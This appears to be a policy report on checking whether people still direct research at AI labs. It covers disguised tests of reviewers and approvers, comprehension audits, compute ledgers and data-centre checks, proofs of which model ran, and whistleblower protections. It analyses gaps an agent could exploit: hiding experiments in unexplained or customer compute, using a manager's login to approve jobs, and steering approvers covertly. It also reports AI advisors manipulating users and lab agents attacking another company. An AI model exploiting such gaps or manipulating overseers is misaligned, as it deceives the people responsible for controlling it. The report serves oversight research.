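*Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) describes a more revealing method. The US Centers for Disease Control arranged for 13 drug-testing laboratories to receive test samples disguised as ordinary patients' samples. The laboratories' error rates ranged from 0% to 100% on samples that contained cocaine. They did better when they knew they were being evaluated, and the researchers concluded that the laboratories took greater care with samples they knew were tests.

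Reviewers at an AI lab should therefore know that planted flaws exist but not where they are. Any extra care they take would then benefit all the work they review. Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence from 1996 that people check automated systems more carefully when they feel accountable for the outcome.

Even a well-disguised test covers only the kinds of flaw its designers thought of. Reviewers might find nearly all the planted coding errors but never ask whether an experiment answers the right question. Misaligned agents might also hide flaws better than human testers do. So a poor score is strong evidence that review isn't working, but a good score is weaker evidence that it works.

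### Bad proposals for the people who decide

Testers could run a similar test on the people who authorize large training runs and deployments. A tester would give the approver a proposal with a serious flaw, then withdraw it after her decision, before anyone acted on it. She should be able to discover the flaw from the supporting records or by asking a reasonable question. A good test case would be a summary of the data filter that omits the removed examples, because the tester could see whether she asked what the filter removed.

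The closest experiment so far involved consumers. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted AI advisors about financial or emotional decisions. Some of the advisors were secretly meant to promote a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), these advisors raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, at least 79% of the people they misled still called them helpful. This is a reason not to rely on approvers' opinions of the agents that brief them, although choosing a fitness tracker is very different from approving a training run, and senior staff have advisors of their own.

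Tests of approvers need sound proposals as well as flawed ones. Suppose one manager rejects 12 of 20 flawed proposals and 2 of 20 sound ones, while another rejects 16 and 14. The second manager catches more flaws, but she is probably just stricter, because she rejects nearly as many sound proposals. The gap between the two rejection rates is 50 percentage points for the first manager and only 10 for the second.

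A senior manager makes few decisions of this size, so the test yields little data. If she received four flawed proposals in a year and rejected all of them, her true rejection rate could still be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. A lab could combine results from several managers. It could also add exercises with past proposals, but the participants would know they were being tested.

Labs could also use the coin flip from Anthropic's trial. When two options are equally acceptable, the lab could randomly choose which one the agent recommends and later count how often people followed the recommendation. This would test many more decisions without putting a bad proposal in front of anyone. It could also test remedies. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents make the best case for every option or first ask people what they think. If either remedy works, the agent's 72-point influence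 should shrink.

### Rehearsed answers, delays and work nobody understands

A team that expects an audit could study its own work beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues would give little notice, ask follow-up questions and look for documents that show what the team knew when it approved the work. These precautions should help, but capable engineers can learn a lot in a few days. If they did, the lab would understand that contribution better, but the audit result would no longer be a good guide to how well the lab understands the contributions nobody examined.

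Some research might be too difficult for anyone to understand. Bodkin and colleagues reply that their standard doesn't require contributors to explain why a model behaves as it does, which researchers often can't do even for models they built. They also expect the volume of agents' work to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. That reply works for now, but it would fail if agents designed training methods that experts couldn't follow even with plenty of time. The team would then fail its audit, and the lab would have to choose a simpler method or stop claiming that its people understand the research.

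Because auditors could choose any contribution, researchers would have to understand all of their work, including the large majority that nobody ever examines. This would be a greater burden than the 150 hours for the pilot. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) found a similar trade-off among 20 professionals who did a data-science assignment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the assignment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and they finished less as a result.

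Pauses add to the burden of audits. If 10% of audits failed, 22 audits would produce about two failures, and each could delay a release. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection against competitive pressure is a rule that applies to all labs. But outsiders don't need the pauses if they only want to know whether a lab's claim is true. Audits without pauses would be much less burdensome and would still produce a failure rate, though the lab would have less reason to fix the problems the audits found.

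### Whether reliable results are enough

One could argue that understanding matters less than whether the research is right. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed it was effective. Anthropic's own study gives this argument some support. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes instead of 90. All 50 participants in the trial had the agent, so random assignment didn't determine who worked without AI, and other differences between the groups might explain part of the gap. The gap is large, though, and a lab that insisted on more human work could end up with worse research.

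But low error rates don't show who made the choices. The agent influenced decisions between defensible options, so it could have settled what to measure and which farms to include without introducing serious flaws into the analysis. In AI R&D, choices like these can determine what the next model learns.

Testing results also works best when the tests are independent of what they test. Unlike a drug, which has no part in designing its own trial, agents at an AI lab may write both a new training method and its evaluation. The filter's higher mathematics score was correct, but the model also bluffed more, which nobody had thought to test for. Someone who understood what the filter removed might have tested for it.

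Relying on measured error rates probably makes sense for routine work that is easy to check and reverse. Bodkin and colleagues think labs should keep requiring human understanding of AI R&D until they can make a strong, evidence-based case that the work is safe without that understanding. A lab that disagrees might have good reasons, but it couldn't also tell a regulator that its people understand the research they approve.

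## Compute accounting and data-centre checks

A comprehension audit covers only a few dozen pieces of research at a time. Compute accounting can cover a whole lab at once, because every experiment, training run and AI agent must run on chips. The lab records how much computing power it has and how it uses it, and an auditor compares the record with physical evidence. The auditor can learn a good deal this way about how much work agents do, but much less about who chose that work.

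### Why chips are easier to check than decisions

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and a frontier lab needs a vast number of them. Each purchase or rental leaves invoices and contracts with both the lab and the seller. The chips also need huge buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, which outsiders can see. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and growth on that scale is hard to hide.

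Compute also has a fixed total. A chip can supply at most 24 chip-hours a day, so a lab that hides a project has to account for its chip-hours by overstating something else. There is no such total for decisions, so if a lab says that people made 400 important decisions last quarter, nobody can work out from this how many important decisions AI agents made.

The fixed total helps only if the list of chips is complete. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, leaving plenty that a lab could rent through another company. The seller would have a record of the rental, but an auditor would have to know which seller to ask.

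### Balancing the ledger

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for such a record. Each lab would log every job that runs on its chips. The entry for a research job would give its owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data it used. It would also name any agent that started the job and any jobs or agents the job started. An agent's entry would give its model, the amount of text it processed and the research jobs it launched.

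In a simplified one-day example, a hypothetical lab has 100,000 identical chips, which supply 100,000 × 24 = 2.4 million chip-hours.

| Use | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 960,000 | 40% |
| Experiments | 600,000 | 25% |
| Internal agents | 240,000 | 10% |
| Customer service | 432,000 | 18% |
| Safety work | 72,000 | 3% |
| Idle | 72,000 | 3% |
| Unexplained | 24,000 | 1% |
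| Total | 2,400,000 | 100% |

The auditor would first check the lab's total computing power. She would compare its list of chips with sellers' invoices and rental contracts, then visit the data centres and look for a random selection of serial numbers. Labs use several kinds of chip, so they would have to convert them into a common unit. If a lab counted a new chip as two old ones when it did the work of three, a third of that chip's work would be missing from the ledger. Dean and Larsen therefore want labs to publish their conversion ratios.

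An auditor can check the lab's electricity use, which would be hard to fake, especially if the readings come from the utility. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts when it is busy and 0.5 when it is idle. The data centers should then draw 146 megawatts if the 1,000 unexplained chips were idle and 147 if they were busy. A hot afternoon could change the cooling load by more than that, so the auditor couldn't tell from the meter what those chips were doing. But if the lab had listed 10,000 busy chips as idle, the reading would be 10 megawatts higher than expected, and the auditor would probably notice.

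The meter also doesn't show what the busy chips were doing, so she needs the job logs. She should pick chips and hours at random from the hardware list and ask which job was running on each, because picking from the logs would miss any job the lab had left out of them. With 300 picks, she would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the unexplained chip-hours. She could then read the code of the jobs she found to see whether the lab had put them in the right row. For customer service, she could also compare the logs with customers' bills.

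Some of the unexplained 1% will be innocent, such as machines that crashed before the software logged their jobs. But 24,000 chip-hours a day is the same as 1,000 chips running full time, and 1,000 chips can do a lot of research. They could run 240 experiments a day that each took 100 chip-hours. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, in a year they would do

$$1{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{25}$$

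operations. That is above the EU's threshold for models that pose systemic risk and about an eighth of the American one.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because labs would be under great pressure to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all the lab's compute, it would be 6,000 of the 100,000 chips, which could do about 7.6 × 10^25 operations in a year. So a ledger could rule out an enormous secret training run, but ruling out a small line of research that agents ran by themselves would be much harder.

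### Which row a job belongs in

A lab can disclose a job and still mislead outsiders by putting it in a more convenient category. Dean and Larsen's most important distinction is between capabilities work and everything else. They count a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the boundary is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases.

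In their example of a lab under no restrictions, capabilities work takes 66% of compute, including 2% for customer conversations that the lab later trains on. Serving other customers takes 19%. Under an agreement to slow down, capabilities work would fall to 20% and serving customers would take 51%. IFP envisions a similar shift, but only if automated research crosses a threshold for severe risk. The lab would then have an incentive to move compute and staff from the risky research into building new applications or making automated research safer.

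For a lab with 100,000 chips, the difference between 66% and 20% is 46,000 chips. A manager who stood to lose that many might sincerely come to believe that some of her team's experiments were safety research. Dean and Larsen worry about misclassification partly because it can happen without anyone meaning to deceive. Unlisted outside compute is another of the loopholes that worry them most.

Labs could, for example, publish their compute allocation every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error and any discrepancy the auditor couldn't resolve. They would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. Readers who know the field could then judge whether a project labelled as safety work looked like safety work.

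Dean and Larsen want labs to start by including this disclosure in the frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move it to financial filings or another channel with real liability. This wouldn't stop a determined liar, and executives might not know about a conspiracy among their own staff. But a chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would have a strong reason to check it before disclosing it.

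Compute recorded as serving customers might be the best place to hide research. Some customers have agreements that the lab will keep none of their data, so the logs would contain no transcript of what the model did for them. An auditor could see how much compute such a customer used and whether it paid, but not whether it was really running experiments for the lab.

### What Anthropic has published

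According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026. IT之家 reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't directly measure the lab's overall effort on safety. The caveat is reasonable, because a team that reads transcripts or studies a small model can do valuable work with very few chips.

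The 6% is a share of research compute, not total compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, an imaginary lab gives 4% of its total compute to research other than capabilities work, which is about 6% of its research compute. A lab could truthfully publish either figure, so a regulator who compared one lab's 4% with another's 6% might see a difference that didn't exist.

Figures from a single week can also mislead. Suppose safety work uses 5,000 chips and all research uses 80,000, so safety's share is 6.3%. If a training run on another 40,000 chips starts the following Monday, the share falls to 4.2%, although the safety teams have lost nothing. A lab that could choose which week to report could therefore influence the percentage. An average over a quarter would be much harder to manipulate.

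EconoTimes also reports that "AI-driven research and development" made up about 12% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute that week. How useful this figure is to an outsider depends on what "AI-driven" means. If it covers all AI-led tasks, which were 26% of the lab's R&D work in August, those tasks used on average about 40% as much compute as the others. If it covers only the compute for running the agents, it leaves out the experiments they launched and doesn't show who chose them. Without a precise definition, another lab couldn't calculate a comparable figure, and an auditor couldn't check this one.

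Anthropic said it planned to have independent evaluators monitor key measurements like these. The 6% and the 12% are the lab's own estimates.

Evaluators could check such estimates more easily if labs had to keep a ledger and publish its totals on a fixed schedule. Evaluators could then pick any past week and recalculate its shares from the same records.

### Smaller models and compute thresholds

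The American laws and bills cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At the rate assumed above, the hypothetical lab would need 29 days to reach that figure even if it used every chip, and 72 days with the 40,000 chips it gives to large training runs.

Kaplan reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Overestimates are easy to make because an outsider can estimate how many chips a lab has but can't see how many of them trained a particular model. If she assumes that 40,000 chips ran for 72 days when only 20,000 did, her estimate is twice the true figure.

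A regulator that relied on such estimates could therefore think a threshold covered most frontier models when it covered only a few. The problem will probably get worse, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability. If that compute fell by two-thirds a year, a model that needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations today would need only 5 × 10^25 next year. The law would no longer cover it, though it would be just as good at running experiments.

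Lowering the threshold would bring more models under the law, but also more companies that pose little risk. It might be better to set the threshold by the total compute a lab uses for research, whatever the size of each model. A ledger would record that total directly.

Tadepalli also favors rules that restrict research compute. He argues that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a lab whose staff get more productive with AI has a strong incentive to buy more chips. In his simple model, tripling research labor but not compute makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both makes it three times as fast. A regulator who knew a lab's research compute would therefore know something about how fast agents could push its research, even if she knew nothing about its AI models.

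### Checks that don't give secrets to rivals

A rival lab wants the same assurance as a regulator, but no lab will let a competitor read its job logs, because they contain the code and data it most wants to keep secret. Several proposals address this problem, and they differ mainly in how much a lab would have to reveal.

AI 2040, a plan by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and must verify each other's compliance. Of the four arrangements it considers, its preferred option is "total research transparency", which would make nearly all algorithms, code and experiments public. Model weights would stay secret, along with some training data and other sensitive information. Research would take place in special data centers that log what happens inside, and anyone could request almost anything in the logs. To stop someone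 from smuggling out a model, the data centers would limit outgoing data to roughly a megabyte per second. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, even if nothing else used the connection.

Under "filtered transparency", auditors from both countries would see everything, but only reports that both sides approved could leave. Researchers could still go home, taking ideas with them. A stricter version would keep researchers and auditors on site and stop them from communicating with anyone outside. The last arrangement would ban AI research that needs a lot of compute. Inspectors could verify the ban without seeing any algorithms, because no such research would be taking place.

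By the plan's very rough estimates, about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under the strictest version that still allows research. The plan's rationale for accepting the highest figure is that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Another of its arguments is that labs would have less reason to race for better algorithms if they couldn't keep them to themselves.

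Total transparency would reveal more about human direction than counting chips would. The logs would include the prompts that agents received and the reasoning they wrote, so a reader could see whether a researcher had given an agent a specific idea to test or had told it to find one. Auditors could establish the same thing under filtered transparency if they looked for it and both sides let them report it. A lab seems unlikely to agree to publish its logs while its competitors keep their algorithms secret, so total transparency probably has to wait for a sweeping international agreement.

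A more modest proposal would require any lab that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at other labs, to weaken the incentive to automate research. If Anthropic's best coding model were available to Google DeepMind from the first day, it would no longer give Anthropic a head start on building the next one. Labs care about such access. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, when OpenAI staff were using Claude Code shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

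Letting rivals use a lab's models would be easier to check than research transparency, because a rival only has to find out whether it can use the model. Rivals could also look for dangerous behavior in models that the public can't use. But lagging labs would catch up faster, which could speed up AI progress in the short term. A lab might also charge absurd prices or offer rivals a weakened copy. And rivals could learn from a model what a lab's agents can do, but not whether the lab lets them choose its experiments.

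### Proving what ran on the chips

Someone who suspected that she had received a weakened copy would want proof of which model was answering her. Cryptography can provide this in principle. The lab first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. If the lab later changes the weights, they will no longer match the fingerprint. With each answer, the lab then supplies a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. She can check the proof, and neither it nor the fingerprint reveals the weights.

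Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation take far longer to generate than the computation itself. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang could generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, while the model does the same computation in a fraction of a second. Frontier models are probably far larger. A lab couldn't generate proofs for everything its agents write, though it might for a small random sample.

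Rerunning the model takes much less computation. A trusted inspector takes an answer, gives the same input to a copy of the declared model, and checks whether it produces nearly the same words. The match may not be exact, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. To limit this variation, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, used the same random seed for both runs, which leaves little room for the answers to differ if both came from the declared model. Their method could reliably detect a model with heavily compressed weights from 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. A rival can't do this check, because the inspector needs a copy of the model.

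These methods could also help confirm rows of the ledger. Suppose a lab says that 10,000 chips only served customers, and tests show they can produce at most 2 billion tokens an hour with the declared model. If the inspector verifies 1.9 billion tokens an hour, only about 5% of the chips' capacity could have gone to anything else. If she can verify only 1 billion, half the capacity might have gone to secret experiments.

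Training runs need a different approach, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes one. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The lab would keep a detailed record of each training run, including its code, its data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, ask the lab which run each snapshot came from, and repeat a short stretch of that run to see whether it produces the same weights. Someone would also have to track chip sales so that a lab couldn't secretly stockpile them.

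Shavit designed this scheme for large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks and would leave many snapshots, but a small experiment might leave none. If each chip saved one snapshot a day at a random moment, an experiment that used one chip for an hour would have a 1 in 24 chance of being captured. The training record would also contain the lab's secrets, so the inspectors would have to repeat the run on computers that both sides trusted and that released only a yes or no.

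In a 2025 paper on verifying international AI agreements, Baker and colleagues proposed combining security features inside the chips with separate monitoring devices attached to them, and with measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. If one method failed, the others might still work. They acknowledged that many of these technologies did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested against attack.

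The options compare roughly as follows:

| Option | What a rival would learn | Evidence about who directs the research |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms and code, but not the weights | Strong, because prompts and agents' reasoning would be open |
| Filtered transparency | What both sides agree to report | Strong only if auditors look for it and can report it |
| Sharing internal models | How capable the other lab's agents are | Weak |
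| Repeating parts of training runs | Whether a large run matched its description | Almost none |
| Proof of which model gave an answer | That a particular model was running | Almost none |

The methods that protect secrets best provide the least evidence about whether humans direct the research, partly because the ideas that people or agents come up with are much of what a lab wants to hide. An inspector whom both sides trust could read the transcripts and report only how many experiments agents had chosen, but the rival would then rely on her judgment as well as on cryptography.

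### What a ledger can limit

An experiment uses the same compute whether a person or an agent chose it, so even perfect meters and unbreakable proofs of compute use couldn't show who made the choice. For example, an experiment to filter a model's mathematics data might take 500 chip-hours, whether a researcher thought of the filter after a disappointing result or an agent picked it from its own list of forty ideas.

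The log entry for who started the job doesn't solve the problem either. In a lab where agents run all the experiments, an agent would have started this one in both cases. A researcher might also start an experiment that an agent had designed. An auditor can still use the entry to find which agent's transcript to read next.

The auditor can use the ledger to estimate an upper limit on how much work agents do. In the example, internal agents use 240,000 chip-hours a day, the equivalent of 10,000 chips running full time. If one chip can run ten agents at once, the lab can have at most 100,000 agents working at the same time. The auditor would have to measure the number of agents per chip herself, since it would rise if the lab switched to a smaller model. She would also have to separate agents doing research from models practicing tasks as part of their own training, because Dean and Larsen's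 category for internal use includes both.

This limit on the number of agents could help an outside inspector test claims about oversight. If all 100,000 agents worked around the clock, they would put in 2.4 million hours a day. A lab with 2,000 researchers working eight hours each has 16,000 human hours a day. Even if the researchers did nothing but read, they could spend only 24 seconds on each hour of an agent's work. If such a lab said that its people understood everything its agents did, the ledger would be strong evidence against the claim. With far fewer agents, the claim could be true, but the ledger wouldn't show whether anyone was reading the work.

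A lab can also use the ledger to limit the compute that agents use without approval. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has discussed capping the share available to its research agents. If the hypothetical lab set a cap of 2%, agents could use up to 48,000 chip-hours a day, or 2,000 chips full time, on experiments that no person had approved. The cap would have to apply to all agents together, so an auditor would check it by adding up the chip-hours of every job that an agent started without approval. Dean and Larsen's log has no field for human approval, so the lab would have to add one.

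Software could enforce the cap by refusing to start any job that would exceed it. Anthropic already has a system that checks agents' actions before they happen. IT之家 reports that the system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions Anthropic analyzed from August, or over 20,000. A compute limit would be simpler to apply than a judgment about whether an action is dangerous, because the software would only have to add up chip-hours.

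Agents could still do important research under a 2% cap. With 2,000 chips they could run 480 experiments a day of 100 chip-hours each, and one of those might produce a data filter that changes how the next model behaves. They couldn't use the filter in a large training run without exceeding the cap, so a person would have to approve that run, but that person might know only what was in an agent's summary.

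## Whistleblowers and their legal protection

An employee may know that the colleague approving a large training run reads only an AI agent's summary. A compute ledger wouldn't show this, and an auditor would discover it only by asking the right employee the right question. Employees can also volunteer information that no law requires the lab to report and no auditor has thought to request.

### What an insider can reveal

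An insider could reveal that approvals are a formality. A lab's records might list 200 human approvals in a quarter without showing whether the approver spent an hour on each or cleared them in batches, but her colleagues would probably know. An insider could also reveal that the lab lets AI make decisions it publicly reserves for people. For example, if a manager let an AI agent use her login to approve jobs overnight, the software would record every approval as hers.

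Insiders are probably the best source on whether a lab has misled its auditors. If a lab left experiments off the list an auditor samples from, whoever prepared the list would know. Auditors also interview staff, but an employee may say less in a meeting her employer arranged than in an anonymous message.

Even a short tip can make an audit much more effective. If an auditor has time to examine three of a lab's twenty lines of research and picks them at random, she has a 15% chance of including the one line that agents run by themselves. If someone tells her which line it is, she can start there and read the transcripts herself.

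Insiders can also be wrong, so documents deserve more weight than recollections. An engineer who never sees anyone choose an experiment may not know about the meeting where people choose them, and someone with a grievance may exaggerate.

### How often employees expose wrongdoing elsewhere

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found a similar share for employees in its 2024 study of 1,921 frauds against organizations. Tips revealed 43% of these frauds, and about half of the tips came from employees, so employees revealed roughly 22%. External audits caught 3%.

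These percentages cover only the frauds that somebody detected. In later work, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds are never detected. If that was true of their earlier sample, employees exposed only about 6% of all frauds. Employees are therefore one of the best sources available, but their silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Rewards and retaliation both seem to affect whether employees expose wrongdoing. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of fraud cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

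An AI researcher would face similar risks, usually without the prospect of a reward. The SEC pays informants 10–30% of what it collects in large cases, so a researcher might be paid for showing that a lab had misled investors about who directs its research. But if the lab hadn't misled investors, it wouldn't owe a penalty, and the researcher would get no award.

Fraud is also easier to recognize than a loss of human direction. An accountant whose boss tells her to record a false sale knows it is illegal, but a researcher who accepts slightly more of an agent's proposals each month has no obvious moment to object.

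### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

Until 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to stop former staff from criticizing it. Vox reported in May of that year that departing employees had to promise never to disparage the company or mention the promise, or risk losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake.

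OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked labs to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

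The Washington Post reported in July that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about another set of OpenAI agreements, which they said required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

These changes removed a financial threat against critics but left the duty of confidentiality in place. A former employee can now call OpenAI reckless without losing her equity, but the company might still sue her if she revealed which decisions agents make there. This may be one reason people who left recently have shared more opinions than new facts.

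### From the internal line to the press

An engineer on the hypothetical twentieth line of research, which develops training data for the next model, might notice that no person has chosen an experiment there for six months.

An employee who doubts that humans are in charge of a lab's research would probably raise the concern inside the company first. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting process for certain employees. The lab must update the person every month on its response and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. An internal report can quickly correct an honest mistake without exposing secrets, but the managers who receive it may be the ones who decided to let AI agents run the research.

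In 2026, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly to keep releases on schedule, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security protocols in response. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated channels for reporting them (杨, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, 2026).

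The engineer would next go to a regulator, which in California could be the attorney general or a federal authority. The EU's AI Office has run an online reporting tool since November 2025 for people who work with the companies that provide AI models. They can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and the office can ask them further questions through the tool without learning who they are. Anonymity protects the engineer less if only four people know about the problem, because the lab could guess which of them reported it.

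A whistleblower could also go to a member of Congress. Congress can subpoena records and question executives in public, but SB 53 would protect her disclosure only if a court counted Congress as a "federal authority".

Going to the press is the fastest way for an employee to reach the public, but also the riskiest for them. SB 53's list of protected recipients, as reproduced by CounselStack, doesn't include journalists. The EU's whistleblower directive protects public disclosure mainly if the person has already reported to the authorities and they haven't acted within three months (six in some cases), or if there is an imminent danger to the public. A 2016 US federal trade-secrets law gives people immunity for revealing secrets in confidence to a government official, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and the immunity doesn't cover telling a reporter.

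### Who has protection

The main laws protect different people for different disclosures:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| New York's labor law, in force | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
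| EU whistleblower directive, in force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not enacted | Current and former employees, and contractors | A violation of federal law, a security vulnerability, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

SB 53 calls the people it protects "covered employees". Late amendments narrowed this group, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected if they report a violation of the act, but only covered employees are protected if they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Exactly who counts as covered is unclear.

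The engineer probably isn't covered, because she builds datasets and doesn't manage safety risks, even though she may know more about who chooses the experiments than the safety staff who are covered.

Even a protected employee has to connect her dismissal to her report. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it had fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 helps somewhat, because if a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

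### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with five co-sponsors in May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill would protect people who act in good faith even if they can't prove that anyone broke the law. It would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep these disputes private.

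In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but in the Senate only the armed services committee had passed one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The bill was still pending on November 17, when *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged Congress to pass it without controls on chip exports. Pressure to remove unrelated additions could also hurt the whistleblower amendment's chances.

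In September, Republican senators blocked efforts to fast-track two other AI bills, both on safety, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley's original bill and the amendment will lapse in January unless Congress passes them.

### Whether a gradual, lawful loss of direction counts

The engineer's lab may not have broken any law. People approved each change to the twentieth line, and nothing has gone wrong so far.

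SB 53 would probably not protect the engineer, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single, very harmful incident. A slow change in who chooses the experiments isn't such an incident, though it could make one more likely. IFP notes that the protections could apply to automated research if an employee reasonably believes that it creates a catastrophic danger or violates the law. She would have an easier case if the twentieth line violated a commitment in the lab's safety framework, because that would violate SB 53, and any employee can report such a violation.

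The EU whistleblower directive covers acts that break EU rules and acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of those rules. One stated purpose of the AI Act is to promote human-centric AI, so a whistleblower could argue that research without human direction defeats it, though that argument would be new and uncertain. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks, which under the Code include loss of control. The whistleblower's information might fit that promise better, but the promise is voluntary and may be hard to enforce for someone who works in San Francisco.

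The federal bill comes closest to covering her, because it requires neither a violation of law nor a catastrophic risk. She would still need to describe a "substantial and specific" danger. In 2010, a federal appeals court decided that the chief of the US Park Police had met this standard when she told a newspaper that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. By analogy, "we are losing control of our research" would probably be too vague, but "two people now check the work of 3,000 agents, and last month they missed a disabled monitor" would have a much better chance. If she worked in New York, she could already use a similar standard under state law.

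Lawmakers could also solve much of this problem by requiring labs to report more. IFP describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026 that would require reports about internal models that can substantially speed up or automate AI research without prompting. If a lab had to report which of its research is led by agents, hiding an agent-led line of research would be illegal, and an employee who revealed it would be reporting a violation.

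### What people revealed in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that improves itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes his argument that the safety work was real but inadequate to the pressure on it, and that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

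Coxon's statements are judgments. They deserve more weight than an outsider's opinion because Coxon had seen two labs from the inside, but they give a regulator nothing specific to inspect. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His statement about the lack of a plan is closer to a fact, and he made it while still working at Anthropic.

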